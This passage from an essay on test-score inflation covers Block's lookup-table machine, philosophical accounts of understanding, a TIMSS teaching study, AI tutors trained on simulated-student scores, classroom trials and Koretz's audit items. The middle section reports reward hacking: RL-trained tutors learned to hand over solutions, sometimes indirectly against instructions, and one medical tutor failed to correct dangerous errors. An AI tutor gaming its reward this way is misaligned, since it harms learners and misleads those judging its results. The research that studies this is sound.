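The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some people took passing such a test, or being able to, as the definition of intelligence. Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long test as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite.
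2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

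A written exam of limited length also has finitely many possible question papers, so in principle someone could write model answers to all of them. A student who remembered every answer would pass any delayed, unaided far-transfer test. Block applies the argument to people too. He says that someone who speaks only English could memorize replies in Chinese, and that a person with a photographic memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation by memorizing replies written by a team of philosophers.

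Nobody could store such a list. Block works with a rough figure of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That seems right, but it means his argument shows only that right answers don't logically guarantee understanding. They can still be good evidence of understanding in students, because human memory is small.

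The coat problem shows why the limits of a student's memory matter. If the price can be any whole number of pounds up to 200 and the discount any whole percentage from 1 to 99, there are 200 × 99 = 19,800 different questions. A student who memorized an answer every ten seconds and never forgot one would need 55 hours to learn them all. With two discounts in a row, there are nearly two million questions, which would take about 5,400 hours. With three, she would have to memorize nonstop for about 61 years.

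Real students have to replace many answers with something short enough to remember. Here one rule is enough: for each discount, multiply the price by the share that is left. A student who gets a random sample of these questions right has almost certainly learned a rule of some kind.

But she can follow that rule as a drilled template, without knowing why it works. As with computer-generated questions, protection against templates depends on how many different procedures and twists a test could require, not on the number of questions.

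Block also mentions a machine more like a well-prepared student, which would store only a fairly small number of conversations and use a set of tricks for everything else. He thought it might do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A prepared student likewise has some memorized answers, some templates and a few habits for odd-looking questions, and she too only has to do well by human standards.

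### Abilities and dependence

We need an account of understanding to say what such a student lacks. Some accounts treat it as a set of abilities. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2016 that someone who understands why a thing is so has control over the link between the reason and the conclusion, meaning that she can explain it, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

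Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, discusses an earlier example from Hills. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone believes this because a reliable authority told her so. She knows the conclusion and the reason for it, but she may have no idea what to say about eating fish, or animals kept in better conditions. In Hills's view, this person doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong.

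Grimm's own account emphasizes seeing how one thing depends on another. He adapts a story by Duncan Pritchard in which a family comes home to find their house burned down, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused it. The boy might simply accept this and repeat it to his friends, or he might see that the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. Grimm counts only the second as understanding, and says it comes in degrees. A boy who sees this dependence has a little understanding, while the fire chief, who knows how bad wiring starts a fire, has much more.

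The idea also applies to subjects that don't involve causes, such as mathematics. A person can learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, or she can see that the sum must be 293.

A pupil who has learned to divide by 0.75 whenever the old price is missing resembles the boy who repeats the chief's words. Consider this variation:

*A shop takes 25% off a coat, then adds £4 for delivery. The customer pays £34. What did the coat cost before the reduction?*

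Dividing £34 by 0.75 gives about £45, but a pupil who sees that the reduction depends only on the coat's old price will subtract the £4 first, then divide, and get £40.

Here is what each account implies that a student could still lack after the four kinds of preparation:

| Preparation | What she may be unable to do | What she may fail to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the heavily tested topics | Answer questions on the other topics | How anything in the other topics works |
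| Drilled templates | Find the printing time when the printer has to warm up first | That the rule works only because printing nothing takes no time |
| Memorized answers | Predict what a cell does when the dissolved substance can enter it | That the flow of water depends on concentrations, which can change |
| Rehearsed kinds of novelty | Deal with a twist nobody rehearsed, such as the delivery charge | Which quantities the answer depends on |

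The student who prepared only the heavily tested topics may still understand those topics perfectly well.

The two accounts disagree about whether complete preparation would amount to understanding. If understanding is a set of abilities, a tutor that drilled all of them would have taught understanding, and the defence from the start of this section would succeed. But if understanding is a grasp of how things depend on one another, a student with Block's complete list of answers could still lack it. The disagreement matters less for real students, because Grimm also thinks this grasp brings the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. On either account, a student who lacks understanding should fail when a relevant condition changes in a way they haven't rehearsed.

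### Teaching for understanding in 47 countries

A school or tutor may not be able to avoid this problem by teaching for understanding. The largest study of whether such teaching helps students in ordinary classrooms answer unfamiliar questions had discouraging results.

*Teaching for near transfer*, by Jerrim, Lopez-Agudo and colleagues, used data from the 2019 round of TIMSS, an international school test, on 280,083 pupils aged nine or ten and their 16,050 teachers. In each country, experts had marked which of the 171 mathematics questions were on the national curriculum, and Jerrim and colleagues treated the rest as unfamiliar to pupils there. For example, a question that involved reading values off a simple line graph was on the curriculum in 32 of the 47 countries.

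The teachers had reported how often they did five things that psychologists expect to help with transfer:

- link new content to what pupils already know
- let pupils choose their own way of solving a problem
- ask pupils to explain their answers
- relate lessons to daily life
- have pupils apply what they have learned to new problems on their own

Jerrim and colleagues combined the answers into one scale. Pupils whose teachers scored one standard deviation higher on it got 0.73 percentage points more of the unfamiliar questions right. Adjusting for the backgrounds of pupils, teachers and classes reduced the difference to 0.40 points. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. When the researchers also adjusted for how well pupils did on familiar questions, the difference fell to 0.006 points, effectively zero.

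If a teaching method raises scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, that last adjustment will hide the benefit, because it compares pupils with equal scores on familiar questions. So the 0.006 figure means that pupils gained nothing on unfamiliar questions beyond what they gained on familiar ones. The 0.40 figure is the better guide to whether these methods go with higher scores on unfamiliar questions.

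One explanation for the result is that the teaching doesn't work, at least as teachers usually do it. Similar methods have often improved transfer in laboratory experiments, but Jerrim and colleagues point out that researchers control those lessons closely and usually test sooner. Pupils' insights from comparing examples may fade over the months without reinforcement. The five practices may also leave out something necessary, such as help adapting knowledge to a new setting.

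The study could also have missed a real effect. Depending on the practice, between 40% and 80% of teachers placed themselves in the highest category of use, which leaves little variation to study. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" and moves on can give the same answer on the questionnaire as one who spends ten minutes on the reply. Teachers might also use these methods more with struggling classes, which would make the methods look worse than they are. The unfamiliar questions may also have hidden some of the effect, since some could depend on a term or convention that pupils had never met and couldn't work out from understanding the material.

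Third, transfer may be hard to teach by any means. Jerrim and colleagues say the transfer they measured was near on almost every dimension, because pupils stayed within mathematics and school. If good teaching barely raises scores on near transfer, we should expect it to raise scores on far transfer even less.

I think the weakness of the questionnaire explains more of this result than the other two explanations do. Fuchs and colleagues' classroom trial, which specified the lessons and randomly assigned teachers to them, raised transfer scores, so at least some teaching can improve transfer. The TIMSS result is better read as a reason not to expect much from telling teachers to do these five things more often.

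Still, if real transfer is even moderately hard to teach, a tutor optimized for test scores can raise them more by rehearsing the variations the test uses most often than by teaching transfer. So the harder transfer is to teach, the more suspicious we should be of a tutor that seems to produce a lot of it.

### Changes that nobody prepared for

Neither philosophical account gives a school a number to look at, but both lead to a criterion that does: **a gain is inflated to the extent that it disappears when the questions change in ways the target domain allows and the tutor did not anticipate.**

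"Gain" here means the tutored students' lead over similar students who did not have the tutor. A fall in the tutored students' own scores isn't enough to show inflation, because the changed questions may be harder for everyone. Suppose tutored students average 70% on the usual test and the others 45%, a lead of 25 points. On the changed questions, the averages are 50% and 40%, a lead of 10 points. Then 15 of the original 25 points were inflation, provided a point means about the same on both sets of questions.

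Any change to the test has to stay within the domain the test is meant to cover. A test of everyday percentages can fairly add a delivery charge to a problem, but not a question that needs logarithms, because failing that question would not be evidence about the earlier gain.

A tutor has anticipated a change if its lessons prepared students for it, whether or not anyone planned this. Popham's distinction between item-teaching and curriculum-teaching depends partly on the teacher's aim, so it is hard to apply to a program shaped by selection. To use the criterion, we need only scores and some record of what the students practised.

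It also avoids the difficulty Block raised. His machine passes because its programmers listed every possible sentence beforehand, and it would fail on any sentence they had missed. A student who relies on stored answers has the same weakness and has stored far fewer of them.

A gain that survives one change to the questions may not hold throughout the domain. A pupil may cope with delivery charges but fail when two discounts apply to different parts of a bill, so the changed questions need to cover a good range of what the domain allows. They also have to stay new. If a developer uses scores on delivery-charge questions to choose between versions of a tutor, the choice can favour versions that teach delivery charges, and the school can then learn little from those questions.

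## Do AI tutors trained or judged on test scores take these routes?

Answering this directly would require training a tutor on human students' delayed far-transfer scores and then examining what it taught. None of the studies described here did this. Some trained tutors on simulated students' test scores, and others tested real students but used tutors that hadn't been tuned to the test.

A simulated student is another language model that discusses a problem with the tutor and then takes a test. Because the score is available immediately, developers can run many thousands of lessons and use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

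### Giving away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor this way on 10,000 mathematics problems. Later work calls it TutorRL. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem again several times with the whole conversation in view. The tutor's reward was the share of correct answers.

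A tutor can raise that share by stating the answer. To discourage this, the researchers had AI judges read each conversation, and subtracted a penalty from the tutor's reward if any judge found that it had given away the solution or taught unhelpfully. Suppose the student gets 60% correct after hints and 90% after being told the answer. Without a penalty, the tutor earns 0.60 for hinting and 0.90 for telling. A penalty of 0.25 lowers the reward for telling to 0.65, which is still more than hinting earns. A penalty of 0.75 lowers it to 0.15.

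These are some of the results on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty roughly tripled both the student's improvement and the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the solution. Tutors trained with little or no penalty also learned to give answers away indirectly, such as by asking "2+3=?" when the answer was 5, even when their instructions forbade it.

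The same shortcut appeared in a medical tutor. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tutor for ward rounds, in which a senior doctor questions a group of trainees about a patient. In early experiments with simulated trainees, the reward depended heavily on whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon. When the reward emphasized friendliness, the tutor sometimes failed to correct dangerous mistakes. He, Yang and colleagues then changed the reward to score the questioning itself and added a large penalty for unsafe teaching. They don't give figures for the early experiments, so we don't know how often the shortcut appeared.

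An unaided test on a new problem should make it useless to give away the answer. The next experiment tried such a test.

### Testing the student on a different problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, describe a training method called EDUARDO, which changes the test instead of relying on a carefully tuned penalty. Each training lesson has five steps:

1. The tutor and the simulated student discuss a problem.
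2. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder.
3. The student tries a different problem 16 times, seeing only its own side of the conversation. The new problem has different numbers or a different story but the same solution structure.
4. The program compares the student's success rate with its rate on that problem before any tutoring.
5. An AI judge applies two pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor said must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution. A tutor that fails either condition gets a fixed penalty, however well the student did.

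The reward depends mainly on how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

**gain = (success after − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)**

A student that goes from 20% to 40% has achieved 20 of the 80 points available, a gain of 0.25.

Macina and colleagues then trained more tutors, each without one part of the method, and compared them on 494 new problems. They also used a separate scoring model to compare each tutor's messages with those human teachers wrote at the same point in a conversation.

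| Training method | Simulated gain | Conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution | Messages scored above the human teacher's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two pass-or-fail conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| With the tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The gain stayed between 0.23 and 0.25 across these tutors, but the share of conversations in which the tutor handed over a solution ranged from 13% to 61%, so a developer looking only at the gain could not have told the tutors apart.

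The 13% is doubtful because, in that version, 27% of the tutor's turns ran over the length limit and 40% of the conversations ended early, and a tutor can't reveal anything in a message that never arrives. Without that version, the range is still wide, at 31% to 61%.

The tutor kept handing over solutions even though the test no longer rewarded it. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any penalty. The simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the answer or copied it, so training gave the tutor no incentive to stop. A tutor can therefore keep using a shortcut after a change to the test removes the reward for it.

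### What disappeared during training

Macina and colleagues also classified the messages of their largest tutor before and after training. Requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. Most teachers would probably welcome some of these changes, and the reward was not tied to any particular kind of question.

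However, the tutor stopped setting independent work. Teachers set such work so that students gradually learn to manage without help, and the benefit builds up over several problems. Each training lesson covered only one problem and ended with a test, so the lesson was over before independent work could help.

A delayed test would give independent work time to improve scores. But lessons on a topic the test never covered would still get no more credit than independent work did here, unless they also helped with other topics.

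EDUARDO could not have shown a tutor taking most of the four routes. Its simulated student doesn't forget between lessons, so the tutor has no reviews to schedule. The training program chooses the problems, so the tutor can't favour heavily tested topics. The test problems are new in only two ways, with new numbers or a new story.

Templates are the exception, because each test problem has the same solution structure as the tutored one. The test is also not fully unaided, since the student can still read its own earlier messages, like notes brought to an exam. A tutor can therefore earn a high reward by getting the student to write out a procedure that works with any numbers, even if the student never learns why it works. The extra requests for justification suggest that the tutor did more than this, but the simulated gain can't show whether the justifications made a difference.

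The comparison of training methods also used one run per method, at the smallest model size, with one simulated student and only mathematics problems. Macina and colleagues treat it as evidence of which behaviour each part affects, and don't claim that every part is necessary. A language model simulating a student makes real mistakes, but it lacks a child's working memory, feelings and particular misconceptions. A tutor that has learned to help it might help people less, or in different ways.

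### Three trials with real students

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a study of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools who used Eedi, a mathematics platform with short units of multiple-choice questions. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and changed about a quarter, so the results don't show what the model would have achieved alone.

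When the pupils tried the same question again, 93.0% succeeded after a chat with LearnLM and 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor. The gap was wider on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the last. On that question, 66.2% succeeded with LearnLM, 60.7% with human tutors and 56.2% with hints. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), but a developer who looked only at the repeated question would have had little reason to suspect any difference.

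*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a fixed delay, involving more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Each pupil practised one of two topics during one class period on a platform called NUMI. About a week later, the pupils took a four-question test with two questions on each topic. The questions were all new to them, but those on the practised topic were generally of the same type as the exercises.

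Pupils were randomly assigned a topic to practise, with or without an AI tutor. The tutor gave hints and guided pupils through their mistakes, while pupils without it saw worked solutions. Half of the pupils also had a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

Among pupils with the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor correctly answered the delayed question that matched their first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). On the corresponding question from the unpractised topic, the AI tutor made essentially no difference. Without the mastery rule, the AI tutor's effect on the practised topic relative to the unpractised one was also close to zero. Results for the second exercise are harder to interpret because the AI tutor slowed pupils down, so fewer reached it.

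The unpractised topic shows how far the benefit spread. If the two exercises made up the whole target domain, a test of only the practised one would show a gain of about 3 points, about twice the gain across the domain. Oreopoulos and colleagues had chosen the topics to suit a review for the coming state test, which is a sensible way to plan a review but also how reallocation starts.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the undergraduates also wrote an essay without AI at the second session, answering a new question on the topic they had studied a week earlier. Graders rated essays by the group with earlier access to AI 0.24 standard deviations higher (p = 0.083). The essay required students to connect ideas and support an argument, which is harder to do from memorized answers than picking an option on a multiple-choice test.

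The students who relied on ChatGPT to write their first essay scored 1.50 standard deviations above the control group on that essay, but 0.14 below it when they wrote unaided. This comparison probably rests on six or seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the tool.

The table compares the measures that came after the lesson itself:

| Trial | Delay | What was new | Result for the AI group |
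| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | Not fixed; whenever the pupil began the next unit | A new topic that built on the last | 5.5 points above human tutors (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4) |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, practised topic, with the mastery rule | About a week | New questions, generally of the practised type | About 3 points higher (p = 0.065) |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, unpractised topic, with the mastery rule | About a week | A topic not practised on the platform | About zero |
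| Contractor and Reyes, test | About a week | New questions on the same topic | 3.9 points higher (p = 0.068) |
| Contractor and Reyes, essay | About a week | A new essay question on the same topic | 0.24 standard deviations higher (p = 0.083) |

Apart from the unpractised topic, every result favours the AI group, but none reaches the usual 5% significance threshold. Students also stayed within one subject and usually within one format, so these are mostly tests of near transfer.

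None of these teams used the results to adjust its tutor. The StudentBench pilot did help choose prompts by students' scores, but it tested students immediately after the tutoring. These trials therefore can't show how selection by delayed scores would change a tutor. The differences that such selection would rely on can also be small and uncertain, as these trials show.

### How delay slows optimization

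Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a tutor raises delayed scores by two percentage points. On Contractor and Reyes's delayed test, a lead of 3.9 points equalled 0.21 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 18.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

**students per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²**

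That gives 15.7 × (18.6 ÷ 2)², or about 1,360 students in each of two groups. With a standard deviation of 16 points, similar to that of individual gains in StudentBench, the number would be about 1,000 per group.

The shorter the test, the more pupils it takes to detect a given difference. A pupil's score on a single question is either 0% or 100%, so if 40% of pupils get it right, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points. Detecting the 3.1-point difference that Oreopoulos and colleagues found would then take about 3,900 pupils per group. Their comparison had roughly 1,500 per group, which helps explain why the result was so uncertain despite the trial's size.

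Delay can also shrink the difference the developer is trying to detect, as it may have done in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. A developer would need about 200 students per group to detect the same-day lead of 0.28 standard deviations, and about 360 to detect the later lead of 0.21.

Finding 2,700 students is hard for researchers who have to recruit schools, but for a company with a million users, that is less than 0.3% of them. The company could compare hundreds of versions of its product at once, although with that many, some would come out ahead by luck.

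Even a large company can't shorten the wait for delayed test results by spending more. If each lesson takes a week and the test comes four weeks later, a developer can fit seven rounds into a 36-week school year, with each new version building on the results of the last. With a test at the end of each week, the developer could fit 36. The developer can start a new version before the results arrive, but can't use those results to design it.

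By comparison, TutorRL's training simulated eight conversations for each problem, so one pass through its 10,000 problems would produce 80,000 scored lessons. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a delayed transfer test would be the proper measure of learning, but they leave it to future work and note how late its results would arrive.

A long delay slows the discovery of better explanations as much as the discovery of which topics earn the most points, so it does not favour honest teaching over the four routes.

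### Training on predicted scores

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the delayed test can try to predict scores from what students do during the first few lessons. This also gives a predicted score for students who never take the test.

Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data*, found that logs of two to five hours of activity gave useful information about students' results on tests months later. The logs came from 739 children in Uganda who used a reading game and from American pupils who used two mathematics programs, 2,644 on one and 428 on the other.

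The prediction was good enough to pick out students likely to finish in the top or bottom fifth, but not to predict exact scores, according to *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The most useful signs included how often a student solved a problem and how many attempts each problem took.

Other fields already use early measures in this way. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which 14 days of data on a product's users closely predicted the effects that changes had after 63 days. They also note that adaptive educational software typically relies on stand-ins for the final outcome, such as performance on skills that the software itself defines.

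Gao and colleagues wanted to help teachers notice struggling students and to help developers evaluate products sooner. They did not train a tutor on the predictions. Doing so would add a second proxy, because the predicted score would stand in for the delayed score, which already stands in for knowledge of the target domain. The two errors add up:

**predicted gain − domain gain = (predicted gain − score gain) + (score gain − domain gain)**

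The last bracket is score inflation. Suppose a new version of a tutor raises the predicted score by 10 points, the real delayed score by 4 and performance across the domain by 1. The predicted gain is then 9 points larger than the gain across the domain, with 6 points of that error due to the prediction and 3 due to score inflation.

The first error can be large even if the predictor was accurate before training began. Students who solve more problems in their first few hours tend to do better on the exam because they know more. But a tutor can also raise the number solved by setting easier problems or giving bigger hints. The students' success rate then rises for a reason unrelated to the exam, much as it did with GPT Base in the Turkish experiment.

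Among pupils without the AI tutor, NUMI's mastery rule raised the share who got three answers in a row right on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points but had no detectable effect on their delayed scores, so the early measure was misleading. Oreopoulos and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase came from luck, from repeated exposure to similar questions or from learning that faded within the week.

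Luck alone could produce quite a few streaks. A pupil with a 40% chance of getting each question right has a 6.4% chance of getting three in a row if she answers only three questions. If she answers ten, her chance of at least one such streak is about 31%, even if she learns nothing. The mastery rule made pupils answer between four and five more questions on average.

An early measure can also make good teaching look worse. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the AI tutor completed about three fewer questions on the first exercise than those without it. A predictor based on the amount of practice would have ranked the AI tutor lower, although it was the version with some sign of a delayed benefit.

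Training on predictions doesn't necessarily protect a test from the four routes either. Gao and colleagues used general features that most products record, but a developer could add each student's success rate on every topic to make the predictions more accurate. In the 20-topic course, where four heavy topics carried half the points, a good predictor would give each heavy topic about four times the weight of a light one. A tutor trained on its predictions would then favour the heavy topics from the first day, before any new delayed test was given.

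The developer could keep the predictor accurate by giving some students the real test and refitting the predictor to their scores. This would correct the error from easier problems and lucky streaks. With each refit, the predictor would also reflect more accurately which questions the test over-represents.

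## How are inflated gains told apart from real ones, and how large have they been?

To tell whether a gain is inflated, researchers need questions that the teaching was not aimed at, because they can't tell from the score that the tutor has learned to raise. They can give students another test of the same subject or add some unusual questions to the usual test. They can also check the results for each question on the usual test to see whether students improved on all of it or only on parts.

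Most of the evidence on inflation comes from schools, where teachers were trying to raise the scores.

### Comparing two tests of the same subject

In 1991, Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard reported on a large American school district that had replaced its commercial mathematics test. In the first year of the new test, the third-grade average fell by about half a school year. Over the next three years it climbed back to roughly its old level.

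That pattern could arise without inflation if the new test were harder and later pupils had learned more mathematics. To check, the researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils four years after the district had dropped it. If that were the reason, these pupils should have done at least as well on it as earlier third-graders, but they scored about half a school year lower. Pupils did well on whichever test the district was using and worse on the other, so much of the gain was specific to one test.

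Later studies mostly compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils across the country. Few teachers prepare pupils for it. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) collects some of the results. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state's test and not at all on NAEP. In New York, the average on the state's eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP average rose in a four-year period that included those three. Other studies found state gains two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

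If NAEP measured the target domain perfectly, a ratio of seven would mean that six sevenths of New York's gain, or about 86%, was inflation. But Koretz and colleagues found that New York's list of standards was substantially narrower than NAEP's. A pupil who had learned everything on the state's list could still fail NAEP questions on other material. Whether that failure counts as inflation depends on how people interpret the state's score. It does if they treat the score as a measure of mathematics in general.

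Pupils may also try less hard on a test that has no consequences for them, but a constant lack of effort would lower NAEP scores every year without changing the trend. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) also lists practical faults. NAEP covers only three grades, and not every year. Its scores are on a different scale from the state's, and the two tests may exclude different pupils.

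They also describe a dispute over how closely gains on the two tests should agree. A panel convened by NAEP's governing board proposed that any growth on NAEP should confirm growth on a state's test, because the two can differ in format and difficulty. By that rule, NAEP would have confirmed New York's gain. Koretz and Béguin object that a question's format is rarely part of what a score is supposed to mean, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is still suspect, even though the format explains why it disappeared.

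A more basic objection is that high stakes may not be the cause of inflated scores. The physician John Cannell drew attention to such scores in the late 1980s, and Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, reads Cannell's data as evidence of cheating and lax test security instead. Nonpartisan Education Review, which published the article, adds that the tests in the district Koretz studied carried no stakes. *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research*, a list on the same site, objects that studies by Koretz and his co-authors have no controls for how schools administered the tests.

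A second test can show that a gain did not carry over, but not why. The pattern in Koretz's district could appear whether teachers had seen the questions in advance or had only studied the format. Some kinds of cheating are also well documented. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) found that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs on the Regents, New York's high-school exams. But schools marked those exams themselves, so we can't infer from this how much cheating there was on the state's eighth-grade test.

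An optimizing tutor that never sees the test can't leak it, so if leaks produced much of the inflation in schools, the school figures overstate how much such a tutor could inflate scores by the four routes. The lack of formal stakes matters less. If scores became inflated in a district where little depended on them, inflation doesn't take much pressure, and an optimizing tutor is under constant pressure by design.

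Phelps also considers the effects of coaching modest, and studies of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, do find small effects. Koretz and colleagues reply that preparation in schools is a different process and that the SAT studies have weaker methods. The SAT studies compare coached and uncoached students and try to adjust for other differences between them, while most of the school studies compare the same pupils, or random samples of the same population, on two tests. The school comparisons are good evidence that gains often failed to carry over, but weak evidence that coaching was the cause, since a leaked test would produce the same result.

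### Putting audit items inside the test

Koretz and Béguin proposed putting audit items into the usual test so that no second test is needed. They call this a self-monitoring assessment. Pupils answer both kinds of question in the same sitting, so the comparison no longer depends on how hard they try on a test that doesn't count.

What Koretz and Béguin call content audit items test material in the target domain that the usual test leaves out. Style audit items test the usual material but avoid features that test writers habitually repeat, such as a certain kind of graph.

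For questions on Pythagoras's theorem, for example, test writers usually choose right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, so one preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Given shorter sides of 6 and 8, a pupil can double 3:4:5 and answer 10 without knowing the theorem. A style audit item could give her a calculator and shorter sides of 5 and 7. Neither ratio would help her find the longest side, which is √(25 + 49), or about 8.6.

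Audit items may be harder than the usual questions, so a low score on them isn't by itself evidence of inflation. We can interpret the gap between the two scores if we know what it was before anyone had prepared for the test. If pupils got 60% of the usual questions and 50% of the audit items right in the first year, and 70% and 52% two years later, the usual score rose by 10 points and the audit score by 2, so eight of the ten points did not carry over to the audit items.

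Test makers can't recover that starting point later from the ordinary scores. They compare one year with the next by repeating some questions, and if pupils do better on those, they conclude that pupils have improved in the subject. When teachers have drilled questions of that kind, the inflation becomes part of the scale.

Audit items therefore work best if they are there from the start. But at the start nobody knows which habits the test writers will fall into, or which ones teachers will exploit. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, and each handles this conflict differently:

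| When pupils get the audit items | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same set every year from the start | Shows the gap before any preparation | Writers have to guess the test's future habits, and teachers may come to know the items |
| Several sets in the first year, then one set at a time | Shows the original gap and is harder to prepare for | Writers still have to guess, though with more variety |
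| Only after two or more years | Can target the habits that teachers exploit | Can't measure inflation that came before |
| One set from the start and another later | Shows the original gap and can target known habits | Takes up more of the test |
| Later, with the same items also given to pupils elsewhere who don't face the test's pressures | Supplies the missing starting point | Is costly, and those pupils may have a different curriculum or make less effort |

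If audit items are added late, researchers can still compare schools. Koretz and Sheila Barron had tried a rough version of this in Kentucky, where the state reused some questions and replaced others. In three of four mathematics comparisons, schools with larger gains did slightly worse on new questions relative to reused ones. There was no such relationship in reading. The new questions closely resembled the old ones, so preparing for one set probably helped with the other.

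Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) criticized the proposal in the same journal, in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*. Koretz and Béguin themselves saw a political obstacle. Everyone in a school system gains from higher scores, and audit items can only confirm the reported gains or reduce them, so the work may need an outside party with no interest in the result. A company that sells a tutor also gains from higher scores, so auditing its results may need an outside party too.

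The lack of a baseline is easier to overcome when studying tutors than when studying schools. In a randomized trial, the scores of students without the tutor serve as the baseline, even if the researchers wrote the audit items that week.

### Three pilots in New York

Koretz and colleagues piloted audit items in New York in grades 4, 7 and 8. State officials had already acknowledged that the mathematics scores were misleading, so the pilots tested whether audit items could detect inflation that was known to exist.

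In one pilot, the researchers put six audit items into each version of a separate trial test, which small random samples of pupils took. In another, they put up to four items into each version of the real state test. The third pilot was unplanned. The state had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested, and the researchers treated those questions as audit items.

The audit items in the first two pilots came in four kinds:

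- questions on material outside New York's standards but included in NAEP's or in Massachusetts's
- questions on standards that New York had but never tested
- questions slightly broader than the wording of a standard
- questions that used more of a standard than earlier tests had, for instance when a standard covered several ways of transforming a shape and the tests had only ever asked about rotation

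Koretz and colleagues had no first-year gap to compare with, so they asked whether the gap between scores on usual questions and audit items was larger for pupils who had probably received more test preparation. Their main candidates were pupils who had scored no more than three points below the "Proficient" line the year before. Schools gain most by getting these pupils over the line, and earlier research suggests that teachers concentrate on them.

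In fourth grade, these pupils had the larger gap on all seven usable versions of the test. The difference was statistically significant on all seven, and at the 0.1% level on six. Both usable seventh-grade versions showed the same pattern. The eighth-grade results were mixed. Of the two usable versions from the real state test, one showed the difference and the other showed essentially none. The two from the trial test had no clear pattern. Poverty was a weaker predictor. In the largest fourth-grade sample, pupils from low-income families also had a larger gap, but the difference was only about a third as large.

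Koretz and colleagues list several reasons why the pilots could have missed inflation:

- **Few items.** With only a handful of audit items per pupil, the gap was a very noisy measure. The researchers had to discard nearly half of the test versions because of this.
- **Cautious design.** They kept many audit items close to the usual questions so that only preparation would explain a difference. Some were probably so close that the preparation worked on them too.
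- **Little knowledge of the classrooms.** They had old tests to study but no data on how New York's teachers actually prepared pupils.
- **A moving target.** The eighth-grade audit based on newly tested standards was too noisy to use, apparently because the state had made the rest of that test less predictable as well.

The questions from outside New York's standards tended to work worst as audit items. Teachers who drill for a test may take time away from the rest of the syllabus, but their lessons had little material from outside the standards to cut.

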